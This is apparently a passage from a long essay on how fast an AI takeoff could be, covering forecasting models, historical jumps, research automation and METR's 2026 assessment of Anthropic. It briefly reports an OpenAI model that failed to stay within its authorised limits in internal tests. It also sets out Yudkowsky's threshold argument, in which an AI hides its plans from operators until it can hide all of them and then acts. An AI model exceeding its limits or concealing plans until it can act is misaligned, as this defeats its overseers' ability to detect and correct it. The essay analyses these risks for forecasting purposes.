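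Christiano didn't believe a prototype would go straight from doing nothing to having a huge effect. If a system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, he argued, a system from years earlier could have done it in a month, and that earlier system would have started the takeoff. He also expected the decisive system to be an ordinary example of technology that was already earning trillions. This argument is good against a prototype with no useful predecessors, but much weaker against the next model in a successful series.

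Such a takeoff wouldn't need much secrecy, either. Companies normally test and use a model for some time before they release it, so a takeoff that lasts only weeks or a few months could begin and end between two ordinary releases. If it lasts years, a company would have to hold back one improvement after another while its rivals kept selling theirs.

AI companies held back strong systems in 2026, including Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) presents 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model. None of this shows that a company was privately years ahead, and a public OpenAI model soon matched Mythos. But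 outsiders can make that comparison only when a company discloses a model's existence and abilities.

The incentive to keep a system in-house may also grow. Sales pay for computing power, but chips that are serving customers can't be used for research. A company whose AI could greatly speed up its own research might gain more by using it than by selling it. A company that stops releasing its best models, though, risks losing customers to rivals, along with the money to buy more chips.

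Holding back from using AI could make a takeoff more abrupt. Christiano thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and later changed their minds. By then the AI might be capable enough to produce several years of gradual acceleration all at once.

Revenue and adoption figures can't rule out this version, because they cover only the systems on sale. The share of research that AI does inside the companies would be more useful evidence, and Anthropic has begun to estimate its own. Sarma and colleagues recommend that all the leading laboratories track this share with standard measures. They warn that no laboratory may want to be the first to publish its results, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable.

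## A single large jump at a well-funded laboratory

A company that already sells AI on a huge scale could still develop a single model worth several years of ordinary progress, and it would already own the hardware to run that model at full scale. Greenblatt, in his reply to Byrnes, sets the threshold for such a jump at two years of overall AI progress, perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute. The largest jump on record, the arrival of reasoning models, equalled about ten months of progress at the current rate, or nineteen months at the earlier, slower rate.

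The smooth record makes it unlikely that such leaps happen every few years. But this scenario requires only one leap, which may come late. How much the record counts against the scenario depends on what would cause the leap.

### A new method on existing hardware

If developers overlook a good method for years while they keep buying hardware, finding it makes all of that hardware more productive at once. For example, if everyone had missed the transformer until 2023, the 352-fold saving that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for that year's budgets could have delivered nearly all of Greenblatt's 400-fold gain in a single jump. The transformer actually arrived in 2017, when budgets were far smaller, and its advantage grew over the next six years.

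Reasoning models are the best-measured recent case. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more training compute GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI language model, would have needed to match the reasoning model o1. To estimate how much compute a given score would normally take, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the compute and test scores of models from one family. On three tests of science and mathematics, early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. Greenblatt puts recent growth in effective compute at about 15-fold a year, so a tenfold increase is about ten months' growth, which matches the estimate from the ECI. Reaching 400-fold would take another factor of 40, and these tests suit reasoning models unusually well.

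Even this gain came in steps. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as its predecessor, o1, and he thinks the reinforcement learning behind o1 had grown about as much since o1-preview. Each of the three models improved on the last by about one standard deviation of human contestants' performance in programming and mathematics. (Somebody one standard deviation above average beats about 84% of people.) OpenAI thus introduced the method at a modest scale and then expanded it, which fits Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version usually comes first. But owning the hardware shortened the wait between versions, and o3 was released only seven months after o1-preview.

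A candidate for the next such method is *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning on the job. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues that current models lack it, which is why AI companies pay for special training environments to teach them to use a web browser or Excel. The essay describes a biologist who examines slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do that, but her work involves many such small judgements, which differ between laboratories and from day to day, and building a training pipeline for each wouldn't be profitable. An AI that learned from experience could learn to make them all, and its copies could pool what they learned. A company with enough chips to run millions of copies would gain far more from this than a small team.

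The essay doesn't predict a jump, though. It predicts significant progress on continual learning by 2030, but also that AI will turn out to lack other abilities. Developers have already solved several problems that once looked like the last obstacle, such as general understanding and reasoning, without producing AI that can do nearly all office work. This is modest evidence against the idea that solving one more problem would be enough to produce it.

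A commenter who replied to Greenblatt likewise expects the first versions of continual learning to work badly and improve gradually, but thinks AI's usefulness could still jump. While people have to check an AI's work, the cost of a task can't fall below the cost of checking it. Once the AI is reliable enough that nobody needs to check, most of the remaining cost disappears. A gain in reliability too small to move an index of ability much could therefore have a large economic effect.

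### The threshold between chimpanzees and humans

A laboratory might also get a jump from ordinary scaling, if general intelligence has a threshold. The main evidence for a threshold is human evolution. As Scott Alexander presents the argument on Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase changed little, while the second brought language, mathematics and spaceships. The second took only about seven million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. That fraction of AI's history since the 1950s would be about one year, though Alexander admits the comparison is very forced.

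Christiano replies that evolution, unlike an AI company, was not optimising for usefulness. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at technology, science or culture, but there was little selection for them, whereas a company would make such changes as soon as it found them. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales leap only because nobody had tried to sell anything before.

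Christiano also points out a limit on how strongly the human case can support a threshold in AI. Suppose that before considering evolution, you gave his explanation a one-in-three chance of being right. Then the human leap had at least a one-in-three chance of happening even if AI progress will be gradual, so it can raise the odds of a threshold in AI by at most a factor of three.

Yudkowsky answers that evolution didn't select humans for building nuclear plants either, but selecting them for chipping hand axes and outwitting each other produced a brain general enough for physics and metallurgy. He argues that since few genes separate humans from chimpanzees, some small changes in design must bring large gains across many fields at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. He grants that AI has advanced by a different route, learning huge numbers of shallow patterns, but he doesn't think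 this rules out the deeper one.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo split Christiano's reply into two claims. He gave a 50% chance that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue whatever makes AI more capable. A commenter noted that if the reply needs both claims, it has only about a 15% chance of holding, and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards a fast takeoff. Ngo answered that the longer a chain of arguments and counterarguments gets, the less confident one should be that the chain still addresses the right question.

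His doubt about the first claim comes partly from research on how animals pass on skills. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill survives for about ten transmissions on average, and at 95% it survives for about twenty. A small improvement in copying can greatly increase the value of culture, even if evolution selects for it directly. One commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow gradually.

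On the second claim, Ngo suspects that researchers will sometimes pursue the wrong approaches for years while hardware accumulates. If so, the threshold argument gives another reason to expect the overdue discoveries described above. Another commenter thought this missed Christiano's point, which was about what people select for, not how clever they are. Someone who has studied physics for years may pick up abstract algebra surprisingly quickly, but that is because they had never tried to learn it. Developers, by contrast, do try to make AI generally useful, and they test each new model for it.

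Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives another reason why AI may not repeat the human leap. In most animal species, nearly everything one generation learns dies with it. If humans pulled ahead because they began to preserve and share what they learned, language models have already had much of that benefit, since they train on what people have written down.

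AI companies' annual revenue of more than $100 billion counts against one form of the threshold argument, in which AI below the threshold is as economically useless as a chimpanzee. A second threshold could still lie between models that are useful to people and models that can run a company or a research programme alone. Christiano expects AI to pass any threshold of generality well before it transforms the world.

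Yudkowsky also describes a threshold at which an AI's behaviour would change suddenly. An AI that can hide 95% of its plans has good reason to wait, because its operators would notice the rest, but it has reason to act once it can hide everything. A small gain in ability therefore changes the consequences completely, and years of smooth benchmark scores would give no warning.

### Steeper gains near human level

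Progress could also become much faster without a new method or a threshold, if each increase in effective compute began to produce larger gains in ability. Greenblatt estimates that language models currently gain about one standard deviation of human performance for each tenfold increase. He can easily imagine this rising to between four and six standard deviations by the time AI reaches human level, in which case AI would pass through the human range in months, or perhaps weeks.

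The estimate for today is based largely on exam results. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by between 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, a US college admission test, and 1.9 on an advanced calculus exam. Greenblatt thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5.

His steepest estimate comes from human brains. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average have about 12% more brain volume and, on average, IQs about 0.3 standard deviations higher. Multiplying volume by ten takes about 20 such increases, which would add six standard deviations of IQ. The gain falls to three standard deviations if a tenfold increase in compute has to cover both a larger model and more training data, because the model then grows only about threefold. The estimate may also be too high because harmful mutations and ageing can both shrink the brain and impair it in other ways.

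The table shows how much the difference matters if effective compute keeps growing 15-fold a year and AI has to improve by five standard deviations, roughly the distance from the median to the best person in a profession of two million.

| Gain per tenfold effective compute | Increase needed | Time at 15-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 100,000-fold | 4 years 3 months |
| 4 standard deviations | 18-fold | 13 months |
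| 6 standard deviations | 7-fold | 8 to 9 months |

Steeper gains alone would thus cut the time from about four years to roughly one. Finishing in weeks would also require effective compute to grow much faster than it does now.

*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues from the rarity of genius that capability gains near that level will be steep. The biological difference between a great physics professor and Einstein seems small. Doubling a language model's training compute seems a bigger change, yet it isn't obvious that this would close the same gap in ability. On this argument, either abilities cascade near genius level, or brains improve faster with scale than transformers do. The comparison is weak because no common unit measures both the difference between two brains and a doubling of compute.

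Greenblatt calls his essay more speculative and confusing than his usual work. His central estimate for the period after AI automates AI research is only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, with error bars he calls huge. Part of each increase goes into running more copies at higher speed. He gives more weight to evidence from past AI systems than to evidence from brains.

A commenter on the essay compiled a series of scores from a virology test, and it showed no sign of steeper gains. GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023, scored better than 43% of human experts, and o3 scored better than 94% of them in April 2025. That is a gain of about 0.9 standard deviations a year, or a little under 0.8 per tenfold increase in effective compute. At four standard deviations per tenfold increase, the models would have gained nearly five a year. But this is a single test, and the steepening might begin only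 at the level of the very best people.

### Jumps in the history of technology

Other technologies offer evidence on how common jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 is a hundred years of progress in five, so it came 95 years early. The researchers counted every jump of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred "large". They also judged whether each jump stood out clearly from the earlier trend, since a noisy trend often produces surprises.

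AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, explosives and superconductors. Twenty of the trends contained a jump of at least ten years' worth of progress, and fifteen contained a large one. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and clear. AI Impacts had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats the results as a loose upper limit on how often jumps occur in similar technologies.

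*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that a trend had a large, clear jump about once in a thousand years on average, but that such jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress. Several of them came when a technology passed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, slightly faster than the ocean liners of its day, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Aircraft got faster as their range grew, and the first to cross the Atlantic nonstop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. The record for crossing the ocean improved at once by as much as it would have in centuries at the earlier rate. Grace thinks that somebody watching the trends could have predicted the similar jump that came with long-range missiles in 1957.

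This supports the idea that steady progress can cause a jump once it meets some separate requirement. But single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, against 0.7 for other measures. Nuclear weapons, for example, were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram, but not clearly ahead in energy per dollar. Likewise, a company whose model leaps ahead in one skill may have a much smaller lead in overall usefulness.

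The researchers also found that the number of jumps depends on the trend one expects. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships jumped eleven times relative to linear or exponential growth, but never relative to a curve that kept accelerating. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of these, at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. Reasoning models fit this pattern, as they brought both a step in the ECI and a steeper slope afterwards.

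The study included two trends in AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years. The image-recognition program AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in 2012, and chess programs were at most about four years ahead, in 2008. But both might count as jumps by Greenblatt's standard of two years. Because AI improves so quickly, a jump too small for the study to record could still matter a great deal.

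### What fourteen years without a jump can show

Suppose that no jump in general AI ability has met Greenblatt's standard in the fourteen years since AlexNet. To turn this into a forecast, assume that every year has the same unknown chance *p* of a jump, and that at the outset every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of *n* years without a jump is (1 − p)ⁿ, so each clean year makes high values of *p* less plausible. Averaging over the values of *p* that remain gives

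probability of *k* more years without a jump = (n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

For the next five years, this is 15/20, or 75%. The chance of at least one jump is therefore 25%.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance of a jump in the next five years |
|---|---|
| 14 clean years, all values of *p* equally likely at first | 25% |
| 70 clean years, counting from the 1950s | 7% |
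| 3 clean years, counting only from 2023 | 56% |
| 14 years, one of which had a jump | 45% |
| 14 clean years, but an initial average of 10% for *p* | 18% |
| 14 clean years, and twice as many chances per year from now on | 40% |

Fourteen years is a convenient period but not obviously the right one. It starts just after AlexNet, which might itself have counted as a jump, and it includes the transformer. Most of those years also lack a reliable index of general ability, so nobody can be sure they contained no jump. Counting only from 2023 avoids that problem, but then the starting assumption determines most of the answer. Treating all values of *p* as equally likely means expecting a jump every other year before seeing any evidence, which is far too often for most technologies.

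The assumption that a jump is equally likely every year is also doubtful. Greenblatt thinks that more computing power, more research and the automation of research all make a jump more plausible. But in the historical study, seven of the nine clear jumps since 1900 had happened by 1960, so more research doesn't reliably produce more of them. The calculation also fits only the first of the three mechanisms, where each year brings another chance of a discovery. If a threshold or steeper gains take effect only once AI reaches a certain level, the years spent below that level provide almost no evidence about what happens once AI reaches it.

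Greenblatt's own estimates are lower than 25%, although he thinks people who work on AI safety somewhat underrate the possibility. He gives about a 10% chance of a jump worth at least two years of progress before AI can fully automate AI research. If full automation takes five years, that is about 2% a year. At that rate, the chance of going fourteen years without a jump is about three-quarters, so the lack of one so far gives him little reason to lower his estimate.

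He raises the figure to about 20% for a jump at any time before AI is extremely superhuman. This includes the first 10%, so it implies about an 11% chance of a jump after full automation if none comes before. He expects that later period to be fairly short, probably between six months and a few years. The chance per year would be higher than before, as one would expect if AI were doing the research.

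## Acceleration once AI does AI research

In the feedback variant, each improvement in AI also improves the AI workforce that looks for the next one. But each further gain takes more work as the easy improvements run out, so progress speeds up only if the AI workforce grows quickly enough to compensate.

Feedback by itself is common. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore separates ordinary feedback from *self-sustaining acceleration*, which AI can keep up without growth in human staff or computing power. The feedback variant needs something close to self-sustaining acceleration, because a fast takeoff lasts months at most, while new data centres and chip factories take years to build.

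### The feedback equation

The usual model comes from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a given set of computers, and let *E* be the effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of S = k × E^λ × S^(−β)

The constant *k* sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles progress. If it is 0.6, doubling effort produces only about 1.5 times the progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of S slows growth by about 30% unless effort increases. The returns to research, *r*, are λ divided by β.

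While people do the research, effort grows mainly because companies hire. Suppose it grows at a steady rate. If S is growing so fast that new staff can't make up for the rising difficulty, its growth slows, and if S is growing more slowly than that, its growth picks up. It settles at the rate where the two effects cancel:

growth rate of S = r × growth rate of E

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research on them, so E rises in proportion to S, and the equation becomes

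growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and growth speeds up as S rises. If r is below 1, growth slows even though the AI workforce keeps getting larger.

### Two worlds with the same past

The table compares two invented worlds. The yearly rates compound continuously, so 60% a year means that software quality doubles about every fourteen months.

| | World A | World B |
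|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| β | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Growth of research effort before automation | 50% a year | 75% a year |
| Growth of software quality before automation | 60% a year | 60% a year |
| Effect of each later doubling of S on the growth rate | × 1.07 | × 0.90 |
| Growth rate after ten such doublings, compared with the start | twice as high | about a third as high |

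Both worlds predict the same curve for the quality of AI software until the day of automation, so a longer record of quality alone wouldn't distinguish them. Data on research effort would help, since software improves faster than effort grows in world A and more slowly in world B. This assumes that returns stay the same once AI takes over, which they might not. AIs doing research could duplicate each other's work more than people do, or less, and r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches the limits of its hardware.

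World A also shows that an r above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. If growth starts at 60% a year, a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) takes about eight years in world A, eleven and a half at an unchanged rate, and twenty in world B.

Automation might greatly increase research effort at the start, though. If it multiplied effort by 100 and λ were 0.6, growth would immediately become about 16 times as fast. The ten doublings would then take six months in world A and fifteen months in world B. So even if r is below 1, progress could be very rapid for a while before it slows. For a takeoff lasting months, the size of the first AI workforce may matter as much as whether r is above 1. But nobody knows whether a λ estimated from the work of thousands of people would apply to a hundred times as many researchers.

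### Estimating r from research effort

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates r in roughly the way the two worlds suggest. AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed set of tasks, while staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 1.07.

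The efficiency figure relies mainly on the cost of running AI, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. It draws on the decline in computation models need to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and on three estimates of training efficiency. These sources disagree so much that the true improvement could be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. The 95% interval for r runs from 0.45 to 2.52, which includes the values for both invented worlds.

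Better data on research effort would help less than the two worlds suggest, because software quality is even harder to measure. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the exact growth rate of research effort would remove 11%.

The method also assumes that effort and efficiency have both been growing steadily for a long time. But laboratories began hiring much faster after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and in the feedback equation, software takes several years to adjust fully to faster hiring. If efficiency is still catching up, the ratio understates r. Growth in computing power biases the ratio upward, because improvements such as the transformer would have helped less if computing power had stayed constant, as it would in a takeoff driven by software alone.

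Other published estimates don't narrow the range much. Tadepalli's list includes 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models.

### A tenfold speed-up in seventeen months

The best-known calculation of how fast such a loop might run is in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The paper uses averages from a study of three fields of AI research, which give a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the pace of progress rises tenfold within about seventeen months. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would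 then take about five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Most models of this kind assume λ is at most 1 because people get in each other's way. A steady history is enough to estimate only the ratio of λ to β, but the acceleration per doubling depends on the difference between them. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, the pace takes about three years to rise tenfold. The 90% intervals for r in two of the three fields also include values below 1, at which progress would not accelerate.

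In another respect the calculation is cautious, because it starts from today's pace although Chan and colleagues expect automation to enlarge the research workforce enormously. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion *tokens* (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) a day. AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens in attempts of up to eight hours at research tasks, so OpenAI's computers could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. With a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ thousands. This estimate assumes that AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

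The number of researchers may also be a poor guide to what they can achieve. Tadepalli points out that the standard equation implies enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If numbers can't replace talent, millions of mediocre AI researchers might achieve little, but an AI that improved in quality as well as efficiency could raise research output by more than the equation assumes. Ord similarly says that a model based on efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leaves out intelligence.

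### When AI does only part of the work

AI will probably take over research gradually, and the tasks it can't do will limit how much it helps. Suppose that AI does a share *f* of the work instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed. A project that took 100 days now takes 100 × (1 − f) days, so the speed-up is at most

1 / (1 − f)

At a company where coding takes a third of researchers' time, an AI that writes all the code instantly makes research at most 1.5 times as fast. Automating half of the work at most doubles the speed, and automating 90% raises it at most tenfold. Going from 90% to 99% allows another tenfold increase. Much of the acceleration therefore comes late, and years of growing automation may have only modest effects on the pace of progress.

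The limit is looser if plentiful work on some tasks can partly replace scarce work on others. For example, a laboratory with few people who can choose good experiments might compensate by running many more mediocre ones. Economists measure this with an *elasticity of substitution*, which is zero if no task can stand in for another. Tadepalli uses 0.61. The table shows how far research output could rise under each assumption if AI could do unlimited work on the automated tasks.

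| Share of the work that AI can do | No substitution | Elasticity of 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | about 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

These are upper limits, and a company without enough computers for all that AI labour would stay far below them. Tadepalli concludes that the share of research tasks AI can do and its efficiency at those tasks both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, progress has to wait for people to do the remaining work. If AI only learns to do more tasks, the company has to spread the same computing power across all of them.

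Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and the range of its task lengths to estimate how quickly AI takes over research tasks. Each doubling of the horizon appears to automate about 60% of the work people still do. About 46% of the growth in the horizon comes from better software, and only that part would continue if computing power stopped growing.

In 200,000 random draws from the plausible range of every input, AI took over tasks quickly enough for an explosion in 85% of cases, became efficient quickly enough in 56%, and did both in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. One reason for caution is that task length may be a poor measure of what makes research hard to automate. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear goals, while researchers also have to decide which problems are worth working on.

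For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected AI to find coming up with ideas harder. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce ideas in large numbers. One participant added that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. If choosing ideas takes a tenth of the work and AI can't help with it, research can speed up at most tenfold, which would still be enough to fit ten years of progress into one.

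In interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw large obstacles. The sample wasn't random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. The interviews also predate the evidence of acceleration from 2026.

### Davidson's estimates

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model combines gradual automation with growth in hardware and spending. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. At Greenblatt's estimate of 15-fold growth a year, crossing that gap would take about three years and five months. Davidson expected growth of at least fivefold a year during this period and thought it could reach 100-fold, which would shorten the crossing to two years.

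He estimated that automating 20% of the cognitive work in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% about 1.8 times as fast. These figures are slightly above the strict limits of 1.25 and 1.67 because his model allows some substitution between tasks. The speed-up grows as automation spreads, and in his simulations it shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

The table gives his probabilities for the time between AI that could do 20% of tasks and AI that could do all of them, assuming the latter arrives by 2100.

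| Length of this period | Counting tasks in the whole economy | Counting tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

The period is longer for AI research because Davidson expected automation to start there. By the time AI could do 20% of tasks in the economy, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research and speeding it up. He called the probabilities unstable, especially the one for under three months. They cover only the approach to human-level AI, not the takeoff that would follow.

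The estimates also depend on how hard human-level AI is to build. Davidson's central assumption was that training it with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ operations. If it took only 10³¹, he put the chance of a takeoff in less than a year at 40% instead of 25%, counting tasks in the whole economy. If human-level AI arrived early, that would be evidence for the lower requirement and so for a faster takeoff. But his fastest scenarios rely on companies quickly diverting a larger share of the world's chips to training AI, and the larger the share they already use for this, the less they can gain by diverting the rest.

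### The time each cycle takes

The feedback equation assumes that software improvements immediately make the AI better at research. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a model before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time one such cycle takes the *generation time*, and shows that accounting for it changes what is mathematically possible.

In the simple equation, an r above 1 makes software quality rise to infinity by a definite date. Researchers use such curves to describe how explosive the growth might be, without taking the infinity literally. Quality can become infinite only if the time each generation takes shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can fit before any date, so quality stays finite however much each one improves. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave an example in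 1985. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, the next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings within four years.

Ord thinks that real generation times will reach a minimum, since chip designs take years and training runs can take months. He finds it plausible that AI progress will go through four phases. Progress would grow steadily while people do the research, then accelerate as AI shortens each generation. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth would continue at a fast but steady rate, then level off as AI approaches some limit.

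A fast takeoff could fit into the two middle phases, because it doesn't require infinite growth. With a floor of one month per generation, and each generation ten times as good as the last, software would improve a thousandfold in three months. The same improvement would take nine months if the floor were three months, about the length of a long training run today. But outsiders would then see a few very large steps between models, so a loop that began with continuous progress could later produce jumps.

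Early acceleration would not show how far the process will go. Ord imagines a measure of AI ability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. That is faster than exponential growth, but the measure would never reach infinity in a finite time, even if the pattern continued. He argues that returns observed over a limited period can't show whether a process will explode in this strict sense. He suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times.

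Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so automated research could keep shortening them. But if a new method halves the computation needed, a company can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time, but not both. It can also improve an existing model with further training instead of starting from scratch. Chan and colleagues mention this as a way around long training runs, but say that nobody knows how far it can go.

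### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, more than twice as often as data. Some participants saw this limit as an engineering problem that companies could solve, and others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

Suppose that research effort in the feedback equation depends equally on the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, so that doubling only one of them multiplies effort by about 1.4. If better software doubles the researchers but the number of experiments stays fixed, r in world A falls from 1.2 to 0.6, and progress slows after automation. If better software also halves the compute each experiment needs, the number of experiments doubles too, and r returns to 1.2.

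Each gain in efficiency lets researchers run more experiments if they can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, but not if useful experiments have to grow along with the most advanced models. In the second case, a laboratory with enough compute for ten experiments at a tenth of the size of its best model can still run only ten after efficiency doubles, because its best model has grown too. Chan and colleagues report that, according to the limited data available, an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs.

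They are unsure whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at it. But automated researchers limited to small experiments might find many modest improvements and miss another idea like the transformer, whose advantage grew with scale.

More hardware would relax this limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes a slower feedback loop, in which AI raises economic output and the extra income pays for more computers and data. That loop could sustain progress after software research stalls, but only as fast as new hardware can be built.

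### Skills outside AI research

Even if AI research accelerated enormously, the resulting AI might not be good at everything else. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that AI research offers unusually good practice because code is text and a computer can check whether it works. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of people doing the work. Training an AI on these, he says, is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

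Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples. Reed also doubts that simulations could replace real examples, because AI researchers couldn't tell whether the simulated practice had improved real-world performance. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known benchmark. In business, the necessary information may not exist until a company offers a product and sees whether people buy it. He therefore expects an isolated data centre to produce AI that keeps improving on tests without becoming much more useful outside it. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

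If he is right, the feedback loop could run quickly for AI research and still not produce a fast takeoff. AI would become far better than people at designing AI, but would learn other work only as fast as companies put it to use. Such a takeoff would probably last years and have large economic effects along the way. Chan and colleagues likewise think that fields such as biology might depend on slow and expensive feedback from the real world.

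The objection is weaker for mathematics, programming and computer hacking, where AI can practise and check the results automatically. AI could therefore become dangerous in some fields long before it could run a company. The leading developers are also connected to the economy. They already sell AI on a huge scale and could learn from how customers use it, although Reed notes they would have to persuade customers to share the data.

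A more direct reply is that an automated laboratory wouldn't need data on every job if it could build an AI that learned on the job, as people do. Reed answers that nobody can develop such an AI without a wide range of real problems to test it on. ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen steeply since he wrote his essay in May 2026, which counts somewhat against his claim. But the benchmark tests AI on small, unfamiliar games, and progress on those is only weak evidence that AI could learn to negotiate a contract or manage a factory.

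## The acceleration measured in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team took no payment but accepted free tokens from Anthropic for the work. They didn't try the unreleased models themselves (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so they relied on scores from Anthropic's records.

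In exchange for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

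The public therefore has METR's conclusions and only some of the reasons for them. METR is willing to criticise Anthropic, and in May METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report from the company didn't adequately support its conclusion. But outsiders can't check how METR weighed the hidden evidence, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public and might have gained from appearing to move fast, though its public statements in August had understated its pace.

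### Twice the earlier rate

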